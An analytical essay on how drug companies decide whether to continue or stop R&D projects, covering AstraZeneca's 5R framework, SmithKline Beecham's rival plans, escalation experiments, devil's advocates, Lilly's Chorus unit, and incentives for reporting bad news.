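Cook and colleagues added a sixth factor, the right culture, because criteria would achieve little if managers kept rewarding volume. In pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*, Menelas Pangalos, who led AstraZeneca's early research, described the change as one from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking" behaviour. The company began asking scientists whether they truly believed a drug would become a distinctive medicine. A sincere champion would say yes, so the question reveals little unless a team can also say no without being penalised. Pangalos thought the culture had changed,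 but he was judging his own reform.

### How 4% became 19%

Paul Morgan, Pangalos and colleagues reported the results in a second paper in 2018. The share of drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). This measure runs from candidate nomination, when the company chooses a compound for formal safety testing before human trials, to the end of Phase III rather than to approval. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives the industry average on a similar measure as 6%, so AstraZeneca went from somewhat below average to about three times the average.

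The 19% can't describe a group of drugs that AstraZeneca followed from beginning to end. Preclinical testing and the three trial phases together take about seven and a half years, longer than the whole of 2012–2016. A company gets round this by calculating a pass rate for each phase and multiplying them:

overall success = preclinical × Phase I × Phase II × Phase III

Roland and Baker calculate each pass rate by dividing the number of projects that advanced by the total number that either advanced or were stopped by the company. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* quotes industry averages of about 66%, 44%, 26% and 72% for the four stages, which multiply to an overall pass rate of just over 5%.

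In 2005–2010 AstraZeneca's pass rates tended to be above average in the early stages and were below average in Phases II and III. By 2012–2016 they had improved in all four stages. The overall success rate is the product of the four pass rates, so no single one had to improve enormously. If all four had risen by the same proportion, each would have risen by a little under half.

The method also means that much of the 19% comes from drugs that AstraZeneca chose before the reform. A typical drug that finished Phase III in 2014 would have become a candidate around 2007. The five criteria could have helped managers decide whether to keep such a drug and how to test it, but not whether to nominate it.

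Senchaudhuri reports that AstraZeneca began 287 programmes in 2005–2010 and 76 in 2012–2016, a drop from about 48 a year to 15. If each programme supplied one candidate, the old success rate would eventually yield about two successful drugs a year and the new one about three. The number of successful drugs would therefore rise by about half, far less than the nearly fivefold rise in the success rate. The company would still be much more efficient, because it would have more successful drugs and pay for far fewer failures.

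### What else could explain the rise

AstraZeneca changed many things at once. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six decades of evidence* that the company's papers describe new approaches to choosing targets, predicting doses, selecting patients and testing safety, so the results can't show how much any one of them contributed. Some of these researchers campaign against animal experiments, and they made the point in a dispute about animal testing, but it applies equally to the written criteria.

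The company also replaced its leaders. Pangalos joined in 2010 and a new chief executive, Pascal Soriot, in 2012. AstraZeneca removed its research head, Martin Mackay, in January 2013, after barely two years in the job, according to Contract Pharma. Guenzel and Liu's study of delayed trials suggests that new leaders may find it easier to drop projects they didn't start. The comparison also leaves out 2011, the year the framework began. If managers cancelled weak projects that year, the cancellations would count against neither period, but the later figures would look better because those projects were gone.

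AstraZeneca had brought in a new leader with a plan before, however, and it had not been enough. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, an executive describes arriving in January 2005 and beginning a "root-and-branch review" of every late-stage drug. The 4% success rate was for the six years that followed. Some of those failures must have been inherited, but this makes it less likely that new leadership alone produced the later improvement.

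Having fewer back-ups also raised the success rate a little. Back-ups fell from 28% of the portfolio in the first period to less than 7% in the second. Even if every back-up had failed, the other projects in the first period would have had a success rate of only about 5.6%. Cutting back-ups to 7% would then have raised the overall rate from 4% to about 5.2%, which doesn't explain most of the rise.

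Drug development was also improving elsewhere. *The endless frontier?* compares projects that entered each phase in 2000–2009 with those that entered in 2010–2013, and finds lower failure rates across the industry in every phase, although the change in Phase III was not statistically significant. This trend is too small to account for AstraZeneca's result, since the industry average was only 6%.

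Chance is harder to dismiss because so few drugs reach the later phases. If 8 of 20 drugs pass Phase II, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. An error that large in one phase carries through to the overall figure. Roland and Baker also observe that companies usually attempt such reforms only when their productivity is at a historic low. That low is likely due in part to bad luck, so the next few years would probably have been better even without reform. But all four phases improved, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for the whole rise.

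Finally, AstraZeneca was reporting on itself. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) describes the second paper as "in-house authored", and Pangalos ran the unit whose success the paper reported. The first paper came out in May 2014, while AstraZeneca was resisting a takeover by Pfizer, and signs of a better pipeline gave shareholders a reason to reject the offer. Its frank account of past failures also made the new management look good. But Cook and colleagues had completed their review before the bid, and they conceded in 2014 that it was too early to see tangible benefits. The company would struggle to invent a successful Phase III trial, since regulators examine the data, but it has more freedom in deciding which projects to count and when a project has ended.

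### Pfizer as a partial check

Pfizer had similar problems and made similar changes in the same decade. It focused more on the biology of its targets and on early proof that a drug acts as intended, and it tightened its review of projects. It reduced its pipeline from 104 new drugs in ten disease areas at the end of 2010 to 54 in five areas by 2020, according to Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal*. Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* gives the company's results, shown here beside the industry averages quoted earlier.

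| Pass rate | Industry average | Pfizer, to 2015 | Pfizer, to 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phase I | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 26% | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 72% | 70% | 85% |
| All three multiplied | 8% | 5% | 21% |

Most of Pfizer's gain came from Phase II. That improvement alone would have raised the combined rate from 5% to 17%. The Phase III rate also rose, so Pfizer had not simply moved its failures to a later stage.

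The figures also show that such measures can be unstable. Pfizer reported an overall rate of 9%, then 21% a year later, and its decisions can hardly have become twice as good in that time. The 2015 figure for Phase II was a five-year average, but by 2020 Pfizer was also using a three-year average, which covers fewer drugs and so fluctuates more. The improvement did last, though, and Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* gives an overall rate of 18% at the end of 2022.

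Pfizer made the same diagnosis and got a similar result, which makes it less likely that AstraZeneca was merely lucky. This doesn't show that written criteria were responsible, because both companies also shrank their pipelines and concentrated on fewer diseases. Pfizer gave up neuroscience, where drugs fail unusually often, and AstraZeneca had cut back its neuroscience research in 2012. Roland and Baker add a third success, Eli Lilly, whose Phase III pass rate rose from 17% in 2005–2010 to 78% in 2014–2018 after it too moved to fewer and better candidates. But they selected companies that had publicly reported impressive improvements, and a company whose reform failed would have little reason to publish its figures.

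### Independent and recent figures

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues used public records to compare 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 (*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, 2025). For each company, they divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the number the company had tested in people. AstraZeneca won 17 approvals from 129 drugs, or 13.2%, and Pfizer won 27 from 234, or 11.5%. The average for the 18 companies was 14.3%.

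These rates look much less impressive than the companies' own, but they combine the years before and after the reforms, and some drugs that entered trials late in the period had not had time to win approval. They also leave out failures in animal testing, which AstraZeneca's figures include. If about two-thirds of AstraZeneca's candidates passed that stage, as in the industry generally, its 4% and 19% would correspond to roughly 6% and 29% of the drugs it tested in people. A long-run rate of 13% lies between the two, as one would expect if performance had improved partway through, but it would also fit a smaller improvement than the company reported.

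More recent announcements don't settle the matter. *Cancer drugs help drive fourth-quarter sales beat at AstraZeneca* (Alliance News, 2025) reports that the company had nine positive "high value" Phase III studies in 2024. AstraZeneca (2026) counted 16 positive Phase III studies in 2025 and expected more than 20 further results in 2026. The counts of positive studies leave out failures, so they can't be used alone to calculate a success rate, and several studies may concern the same drug. With more than 100 Phase III studies in progress, the company would produce many positive results even at an ordinary success rate.

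### The price of a high success rate

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) raises a different objection, that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. It suggests that a better test would be whether the framework can speed up work on unfamiliar biology. This matters because the first criterion calls for strong evidence about the target, which is easiest to find where other scientists have already done the research. Clinical Leader (2013) reported that AstraZeneca had also narrowed its research to the disease areas where it was strongest.

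The reform was partly meant to select projects with better odds, so such selection doesn't make the improvement an illusion. But a company can also raise its success rate by rejecting difficult projects that would have been worth the risk. Neither the 4% nor the 19% would include those false stops, because both figures count only projects that reached nomination.

Consultants at IQVIA argue that companies should not try to maximise their success rate across all research and development. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, even though it owned Humira, an arthritis drug that earned nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. AbbVie's rate is low partly because the study counts only a drug's first approval, not later approvals for other diseases, of which Humira had many.

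## SmithKline Beecham's rival plans and independent valuations

Written criteria like AstraZeneca's make a team answer certain questions, but a committee that receives one plan and one estimate of its value from the same team can do little except accept or reject them. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham began asking each team for several plans and had people outside the team help value them. Paul Sharpe, a manager at the company, and Tom Keelin, of the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group, described the reform in Harvard Business Review in 1998.

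### Money for the best advocate

According to an HSTalks lecture on the case, a project leader under the old system pitched to one manager, then to that manager's superior, and so on up the hierarchy. Each level wanted something changed, so decisions took a very long time. Leaders also chose whichever analysis made their project look best, which made projects hard to compare.

Top executives could not easily correct for this. *Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics* (Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak, 2014) draws on Sharpe and Keelin's article to explain why. No single executive knew enough about all the projects, and executives could not tell from a valuation how much thought had gone into it. One executive suggested to Sharpe and Keelin that dishonest people could use figures to mislead. Funding therefore depended mainly on how well a project's champion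 could argue for it.

The remark implies dishonesty, but a leader with an optimistic yet defensible sales forecast could also win money at a more cautious colleague's expense.

### Four plans for each project

R&D Today, a website run by an association for research managers, summarises the new process. Each team had to write four plans:

- a baseline plan, which continued the project as it was;
- a "buy-up" plan, which used more money to widen the project or speed it up;
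- a "buy-down" plan, which did less with less money;
- a minimal plan, which closed the project but kept as much as possible of what the team had learned.

The templates in the HSTalks lecture include halving and doubling the budget. A team with half the money might drop part of a study, or drop the tablet version of a drug and develop only the injection.

The minimal plan makes it easier to see what a company gives up by continuing. The rule for sunk costs compared a project's expected earnings with its remaining costs and expected losses. If stopping would bring in something too, the project has to beat that as well:

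p × V > C + L + S

Here S is what the company could get by stopping, for instance by selling its data to another firm. If a drug has a 16% chance of earning $2 billion, remaining costs of $300 million and no other expected losses, continuing is worth $20 million on average. A committee that sees only the team's plan should therefore approve it. But if the company could sell the project for $40 million, it should stop.

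Senior managers reviewed the plans before anyone had valued them, so no one could favour a plan because of its forecast. They could ask for other plans at this meeting, but once they had approved the list they could not complain that the team should have considered something else. A champion could still write a hopeless buy-down plan to make full funding look like the only sensible choice, and this first meeting was the best opportunity to catch it.

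### Valuing the plans and choosing between them

The company then valued every plan by the same method, using decision trees. A decision tree sets out the possible results of each stage of a project, with a probability for each result and a value for each final outcome. Its main advantage for a reviewer is that it breaks a broad judgement into smaller ones. Suppose a team gives its drug a 20% chance of success because it expects a 40% chance of passing Phase II and a 50% chance of passing Phase III. If similar drugs have passed Phase II only 20% of the time, the reviewer can ask why this one should do twice as well. With the lower figure, the overall chance falls to 10%.

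The HSTalks lecture attributes this work to an independent analysis team, while R&D Today describes consultants and colleagues from inside and outside the project compiling the information together. Each project received an upper and a lower valuation, which the selection panel debated until everyone was content.

After the panel had settled the valuations, an internal consulting group put together a portfolio of plans for the company to fund and presented it to the panel. This order made it hard for a champion whose project had lost funding to reopen the valuations.

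A simplified example with invented figures shows why the extra plans mattered. A company has $300 million to spend on three drugs. The table gives each plan's cost, followed by its expected earnings, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimal | 10 → 30 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 40 |
| Buy-down | 50 → 260 | 50 → 120 | 50 → 150 |
| Baseline | 100 → 300 | 100 → 200 | 100 → 250 |
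| Buy-up | 200 → 360 | 200 → 500 | 200 → 300 |

If each team submits only its baseline plan, the company can afford all three and expects to earn $750 million. With all the plans available, its best choice is to cut A and C to their buy-down plans and give the savings to B. It still spends $300 million but now expects to earn $910 million.

C's champion could correctly object that the cut costs the company $100 million in expected earnings. The panel could reply that the cuts to A and C lose $140 million in total, while the same money spent on B gains $300 million. Under the old system, the panel could not have given this answer because nobody had worked out what a larger budget could do for B.

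The whole gain in this example came from having more plans to choose from, as no estimate became more accurate. A company could therefore get some of the reform's benefit even if its teams still did their own valuations. Because SmithKline Beecham introduced both changes together, it is impossible to tell how much the independent valuations contributed.

### What the $2.6 billion figure measures

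Menke (2013), in *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective*, reports that the reform, which cost several million dollars, raised the expected value of the company's drug portfolio by $2.6 billion. R&D Today describes the result as a projected threefold improvement in return on assets.

Both figures are forecasts. Menke distinguishes expected value from realised value, the money a company eventually makes. Menke considers it almost impossible to say how much realised value comes from choosing projects well, because so much depends on what manufacturing and sales staff do later. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. For example, EVERSANA, which advises drug makers, writes that SmithKline Beecham publicly claimed its review had added $2.6 billion in value.

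The optimizer's curse may also have inflated the gain, because the company picked the new portfolio's plans, but not the old ones, for their high valuations. The effect was probably limited, since four plans for one drug share the biggest uncertainty, which is whether the drug works.

The people reporting the gain were not impartial either. Sharpe worked for the company, and Keelin's consultancy sold this kind of analysis. Menke helped develop the approach at the same consultancy. He also finds that drug companies with the best portfolio management have outperformed the stock market. But a company with successful drugs can more easily afford careful planning, so the success may have come first.

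According to R&D Today, the reform produced a process that people inside the company accepted as fair, which was an achievement because the old system had depended on advocacy. The process may not have lasted long after SmithKline Beecham merged with Glaxo Wellcome in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline. The new company divided its early research among six units, and Schlapp and colleagues report that it offered scientists and executives substantial rewards for advancing drugs from their own unit. A central board still decided which drugs went on to the larger Phase II trials, but the people supplying its information again had a strong reason to favour their own projects.

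### Do managers stop when the figures tell them to?

SmithKline Beecham changed how it valued projects but still relied on a panel of senior managers to act on the results. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested whether senior executives would abandon a failing new product and what might make them more willing to.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes a version of the case in which a company can spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for large trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody can fix. An analyst's new forecast puts the value of continuing well below the guaranteed cash from dropping the valve and selling the equipment. The researchers gave the financial information from the 1997 experiment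 to 20 academic experts, and all of them chose to stop. Between 45% and 100% of the executives continued, depending on the condition. In the control group, 14 of 41 continued.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to reduce executives' bias toward staying with a failing product. Neither giving the executives better information nor having them write their own stopping rule at launch helped much. Committing them at launch to a rule already set for them worked better, as did giving the later decision to someone new. The new decision-maker was marginally less likely to stay with the failing product, but neither method brought commitment down to the control group's level.

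The difference between the two kinds of rule matters when designing a gate, because a manager who has written a rule may feel entitled to change it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some managers in the 1997 experiment ignored the stopping rule they had set themselves.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that rival plans and careful valuations are enough. The managers in the valve case knew they would get a guaranteed price if they stopped, an option much like a minimal plan, and an analyst had done the valuation for them, but many still continued. SmithKline Beecham's panel had the advantage of seeing other drugs that needed the money.

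### Who counts as a new decision-maker

If Staw is right about self-justification, a new manager should do better because they have no earlier decision to defend. The 2006 experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues points to a different reason. They gave the valve case to 142 people, about two-thirds of them business students and the rest mid-level managers. Some made the launch decision themselves and became the product's manager, with a promotion at stake. Others only gave an anonymous opinion before their boss decided, and in the scenario they then worked on something else for two years.

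The researchers excluded people who had not favoured the launch, and 68 of the remaining 130 continued with the failing valve. Those who had made the first decision were more likely to continue. But once the researchers took account of how promising each person now thought the product was, having made that decision no longer had a statistically significant effect. People who had merely formed a good opinion of the valve at the start also tended to stay with it.

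Participants who had started out more hopeful judged the same new evidence of poor market share more favourably. Participants also gave more weight to a factor when its news was good and less when it was bad, although nothing they had read suggested that its importance had changed. The market as a whole had grown faster than expected, but the analyst's original report had attributed 70% of the product's prospects to market share and only 8% to market growth.

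Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project. That rules out an executive who has listened to a champion's presentations for three years, even if someone else approved every stage. The result comes from one laboratory study in which everyone had at least thought about the launch, so it doesn't rule out that responsibility matters more when people's involvement differs more widely.

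Evidence from working organisations is more mixed. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. A commercial lending study cited by Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

Keeping the same decision maker may sometimes be better. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) initially presented a project as a real option, meaning one that the company can expand or abandon after a specified event. People who had assessed the project in this form later saw bad news about the event as more negative and more important, and escalated less, than newcomers. A manager who has agreed in advance that a particular trial will decide a drug's future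 may therefore take a bad result more seriously than a successor who never made that plan. The two findings are compatible if the most important factor is whether the first decision included a clear occasion for stopping.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A cheaper alternative to independent valuation is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred choice regardless of their own view. Experiments suggest this works less well than having a member who really disagrees.

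In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high amount, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions, so only their perceived sincerity could explain a difference. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly added support for their original view, while those who had faced dissent that seemed sincere considered other possibilities.

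Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether devil's advocates did worse than real dissenters because people were unsure what the advocate really believed. They varied whether the group knew the advocate's own opinion and whether it matched the assigned position, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter still did better. In another experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Differences of opinion within the group did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop people looking mainly for information that supported their preferred choice.

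The psychologist Charlan Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with someone who is only playing a part, but someone who actually disagrees makes them think. She adds that a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to speak.

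These studies mostly measured what people thought or which information they sought, and a group can think more widely and still make a bad decision. Sincere dissent doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Boisjoly and Thompson opposed the Challenger launch, and their managers overruled them. A company can't produce a sincere opponent on demand, but it can ask a second group of analysts to value a project before they hear the team's figure. If their figure is lower, they will have a real disagreement to defend.

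### What independence costs

*Strategic Resource Allocation*, a theoretical study, starts from the observation that senior managers have less precise information about a project than the people running it. To make full use of what those people know, senior managers would have to delegate the decision and lose control of it. Companies face a similar choice when hiring an outside evaluator. In a model by Schlapp and colleagues, the better option depends on how accurate the outsider is compared with the company's own staff.

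A simple calculation shows how much accuracy a company might give up. A hypothetical company has 100 projects, 50 good and 50 bad. It gains 1 for each good project it approves and loses 1 for each bad one. The team's own tests classify a project correctly 90% of the time, and an outsider's tests 70% of the time.

If teams report honestly, the company approves 45 good projects and 5 bad ones, for a net gain of 40. If it relies on the outsider, it approves 35 good projects and 15 bad ones, for a gain of only 20, and it stops 15 good projects instead of 5. Now suppose teams report a fraction m of their bad results as good. The company's gain becomes

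40 × (1 − m)

This falls below the outsider's 20 only if teams conceal more than half of their bad results. A company with mildly biased teams can therefore do worse if it replaces their judgement with that of an honest but poorly informed outsider.

The balance changes if approving a bad project loses 3 instead of 1. Following honest teams still yields a gain of 30, but that gain disappears once they conceal about 23% of their bad results. The outsider's advice is no longer worth following either, because 35 good approvals don't make up for 15 bad ones when each bad one loses 3. If teams conceal more than 23%, the company would do better to reject everything, including all 50 good projects. An AI lab that gives outside testers only a few days with a dangerous model risks putting itself in this position, because the testers' independence is of little use without enough time and access to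 find out what the team knows.

The escalation experiments can't show how often a new decision-maker would stop a good project, because in the valve case stopping was always the right answer. Someone who cancelled everything would have scored perfectly. To measure both kinds of error, researchers would also need cases like olaparib in 2011, where the project deserved to continue despite bad news.

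SmithKline Beecham preserved its project teams' knowledge by making only part of the process independent. The teams still wrote the plans, because they knew best what could be done with a drug given more or less money, and people on the project helped compile the information behind the valuations. This also let a team influence the result through the facts it supplied.

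## Separate test units and rewards for stopping a project

In the early 2000s the American drug company Eli Lilly went further than SmithKline Beecham in making the evidence independent of project teams. It gave some of its drug candidates to a separate unit, Chorus, which looked for the cheapest trials that could show whether a drug was likely to fail, and ran them itself. Other companies have left projects with their teams and tried to reward people for ending projects.

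### How Chorus worked

Lilly scientist Neil Bodick designed Chorus, and Michael Clayman, formerly the company's head of regulatory affairs and safety, ran it. The most detailed description of its rules is in Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), which Bodick wrote with another Lilly executive, Robert Armstrong, and an outside co-author. Chorus had 24 employees, 15 of them senior scientists. They planned and supervised the work, while 75 outside firms did most of the manufacturing, toxicology and clinical trials, and 50 outside experts gave advice.

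Nobody at Chorus followed a drug into later development, and each person worked on several drugs at once. A Chorus scientist therefore had much less to lose from a drug's failure than a project leader who had spent years on it.

Chorus controlled a drug's development up to proof of concept, meaning evidence from small trials in people that the drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects. Its managers judged each possible experiment by how much the result would change the drug's chance of reaching the market, and revised their plans weekly or even daily. At the end they recommended continuing or stopping, and Lilly's main research organisation decided whether to take the drug back and pay for larger trials.

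In *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, Longman describes how Chorus tested a painkiller that Lilly had shelved because a chemically similar compound was toxic. Chorus gave volunteers a liquid every half hour for six hours to imitate a slow-release version, which an ordinary team would have developed early on. It tested the drug on just 35 healthy people by applying a mildly painful stimulus and measuring how sensitive the surrounding area became. The drug worked as well as gabapentin, an established medicine, and clearly better than a placebo. The feared toxicity did not appear.

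Chorus assumed that a new candidate had a 10% chance of reaching the market, and designed its trials so that a good result would raise this to at least 25%. Bayes' rule shows how informative such a trial has to be:

odds after a good result = odds before × (chance of a good result if the drug will succeed ÷ chance of one if it will fail)

Raising a drug's chance of success from 10% to 25% means raising its odds from 1:9 to 1:3, so a good result must be three times as likely for a drug that will succeed as for one that will fail. A trial that passes 90% of the eventual successes can also pass 30% of the failures and still meet the target, so a small trial may be enough. But the percentages came from the judgement of Clayman and his colleagues, and an optimistic starting figure would make every later one too high.

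In two other cases in Harvard Business Review, Chorus ended a probable false go and reversed a probable false stop. Lilly began developing the first drug, X32, for psychosis in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that little of it reached the central nervous system, but the team argued that tiny amounts might be enough. Lilly gave X32 to Chorus in 2006, and within seven months small trials had shown that it didn't work. Lilly had dropped the second drug, 4AB, before testing it in people because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus found no such problem and saw signs of a benefit, so Lilly resumed development. However, Bodick and Armstrong had a strong incentive to choose flattering examples.

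### What the savings figures compare

The painkiller reached proof of concept in 29 months, compared with an average of 40 at Lilly, and cost $3.2 million. Clayman compared this with an industry estimate of about $15 million for Phase I alone. Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015) reported in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* that Chorus had substantially improved time and cost over its first ten years. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) estimated in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* that Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive as Lilly's traditional model, and named better success in Phase II as the most important factor.

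The comparison of times overstates Chorus's advantage because Lilly's ordinary teams also worked on manufacturing and formulation before proof of concept, so that a successful drug could move on quickly. Clayman told Longman that a successful Chorus drug needed another 6 to 12 months of preparation. Adding this to the painkiller's 29 months gives 35 to 41 months, compared with the usual 40, so the saving is at most five months and could be nothing. Drugs that fail never need the extra work, so Chorus keeps the whole saving on them. Since most drugs fail, the total saving could still be large.

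The projects also differed. According to *Open innovation and external sources of innovation*, Lilly considered Chorus better suited to drugs with less proven targets and higher technical risks, so its success rate would understate its performance. But Chorus avoided drugs with complex manufacturing problems and those, such as treatments for heart failure, whose benefits are hard to predict from a short trial. It also began with four drugs that Lilly had shelved, and previous research may have made these cheaper to test. The net effect of these differences on the comparison is unclear.

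The improvement in Phase II is also hard to interpret. If an early test removes the weakest drugs, those that remain will do better in the next phase even if no additional drug reaches the market. A better measure would be the number of approved drugs per dollar spent. When Longman was writing, around 2007, no Chorus drug had reached an FDA application. Lilly as a whole spent $40 billion on research and development between 2006 and 2014 and won four approvals, the second-worst ratio among the 13 companies that Schuhmacher and his co-authors compared. Chorus accounted for only a tenth of Lilly's early-stage spending, so these figures can't settle whether it worked, but its gains were evidently too small to prevent poor results for the company as a whole in those years.

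Owens and colleagues worked for Lilly, so the company was reporting on its own work, as AstraZeneca did. Lilly could have made a much fairer comparison by randomly assigning suitable drugs to Chorus or an ordinary team and following both groups to approval. On the published evidence, Chorus probably identified failures faster and more cheaply, but whether it produced more medicines is much less certain.

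### Quick win, fast fail

Chorus was a working version of a wider strategy that Steven Paul, who had run Lilly's research, and several colleagues called "quick win, fast fail" in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). They argued that a company should spend more before Phase II to find out whether a drug does anything for the disease. Fewer drugs then enter the expensive trials, each with a better chance of success, and the company puts the savings into finding new candidates.

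Paul and his colleagues assumed pass rates of 54%, 34% and 70% in Phases I, II and III, and costs per drug of $15 million, $40 million and $150 million. At those rates, 100 drugs entering Phase I would yield about 13 that complete Phase III, at roughly $500 million each. If the company added a $5 million test of each drug before Phase II, and the test caught half of the drugs that would fail in that phase, the cost per successful drug would fall to about $465 million.

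But if the test also wrongly stops one in ten of the drugs that would have passed Phase II, the cost rises again to about $486 million, and the company gets one fewer successful drug. These figures leave out the cost of discovering the drugs, which would make each false stop even more expensive. The strategy therefore depends on an early test that rarely rejects a good drug, and for many diseases no such test exists.

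### Paying people to stop

A separate unit is unnecessary if a project's own team will report bad news and recommend stopping. To encourage this, Merck's then head of research, Peter Kim, was promising stock options to scientists who gave up on losing projects, BusinessWeek reported in 2007. There appears to be no published data on how many scientists received them or whether projects ended sooner as a result. In December 2012, Scrip's *Did lack of R&D success catch up with Merck's Peter Kim?* ranked him last of four research chiefs, but a ranking of his overall performance can't show whether the options worked.

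Astro Teller, who runs X, the experimental research lab of Google's parent company, said in a 2016 talk that the lab had given bonuses to everyone on teams that ended their own projects. A Harvard Business Review article mentions a semiconductor maker whose product development became more productive after it changed its rewards to favour fast failure based on evidence. The article doesn't name the company or give any figures. These examples show that companies are willing to reward people for stopping projects, but they provide little evidence about the results.

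The same article describes a chemicals company that tried stricter reviews and deadlines instead. Its failure rate didn't improve, because skilled champions always found the numbers they needed. The company reported doing better after it began recruiting truth-seeking people for early projects and success-seeking people for later ones. The article again gives no figures, and better recruitment could have helped for other reasons.

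### Why a company may have to cancel less often

In *Is no news bad news?* (1997), Levitt and Snyder used a mathematical model to work out how a company should pay a manager for reporting bad news. In the model, the manager works on a project either carefully or carelessly, and the company can't see which. The manager then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it, and the company decides whether to cancel. If the project continues, everyone eventually sees whether it succeeds.

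If G is the gain from success and B the loss from failure, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is at least

B / (B + G)

Suppose success earns the company $20 million and failure loses it $30 million. The break-even chance of success is then 30/50, or 60%. Suppose also that there are only three kinds of project, with values in millions of dollars.

| Project | Chance of success | Expected value of continuing | Share if manager is careful | Share if manager is careless |
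|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Promising | 90% | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| Doubtful | 50% | −5 | 25% | 25% |
| Hopeless | 10% | −25 | 25% | 50% |

Careful work takes effort that the manager values at $0.5 million, so the company has to offer a bonus that makes the effort worthwhile. The company pays no bonus if a project continues and fails.

Suppose the company cancels only hopeless projects and pays $2.5 million for a success. A manager with a hopeless project could call it promising and keep a 10% chance of the bonus, worth $0.25 million. The company must therefore pay at least that much for an honest report that a project is hopeless. With these two bonuses, a careful manager expects $1.5 million and a careless one $1 million, and the difference is just enough to compensate the careful manager for the extra effort. A project is worth $6.25 million to the company on average, so it keeps $4.75 million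 after bonuses.

If the company also cancels doubtful projects, the average value of its projects rises to $7.5 million. But a manager with a doubtful project has a 50% chance of the success bonus, so the payment for an honest report must rise to half of that bonus. Careless managers gain most from this payment because more of their projects end in cancellation. To make careful work worthwhile again, the company has to double the success bonus to $5 million and pay $2.5 million for a report that leads to cancellation. A careful manager then earns $3.5 million on average, which leaves the company only $4 million.

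The company therefore does better by letting doubtful projects continue, even though each loses $5 million on average. If it cancels a project, it never sees the outcome, which is its only evidence of how well the manager worked. In the full model, Levitt and Snyder prove that a company that wants careful work should always continue some projects just below the break-even point.

This policy is hard to keep to because once a manager admits that a project is doubtful, the company can save $5 million by breaking its promise and cancelling. Managers who expect this will call their doubtful projects promising. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the manager decide whether to cancel. With bonuses of $2.5 million for success and $0.25 million for stopping, the manager would choose to continue a doubtful project and have no reason to continue a hopeless one. Executives can also make their promise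 more credible by moving a team off site with its own budget, or by being too busy to interfere. If a company can do none of these things, it may be better off not asking for early warnings.

Bad news is cheaper to get from people who didn't create the situation they are reporting on. Levitt and Snyder give independent auditors as an example, and Chorus is another, since its staff had not discovered the drugs they tested. But an auditor who later finds a mistake in the original audit has a reason to hide it, and a Chorus scientist who had rejected a good drug would also have a reason to hide the mistake.

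Levitt and Snyder supported the model with anecdotes and did not test it on company data. The model also assumes that the company bears the whole loss when a project fails, so it is a poor guide for an AI project that could harm people outside the lab.

### When stopping pays too well

Paying managers to cancel projects can do harm if the payment is too large. In the same example, with a success bonus of $2.5 million, a manager expects $1.25 million from continuing a doubtful project and $2.25 million from continuing a promising one. If the company pays more than $2.25 million for stopping, managers will end even their promising projects. Even $1 million is too much. Managers would still stop only the hopeless projects, but careful work would no longer be worth the effort, because a careless manager would collect the payment more often.

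A bonus for stopping can also influence the choice of tests. A scientist who wants to end a project can run a trial too small to detect a real benefit and truthfully report that it found none. This is the reverse of progression-seeking and just as hard for a committee to notice. Paying people to run a decisive experiment, whatever the result, avoids the problem. Chorus's managers aimed for this when they asked staff to be loyal to the experiment rather than the product, though someone still has to judge whether an experiment was decisive.

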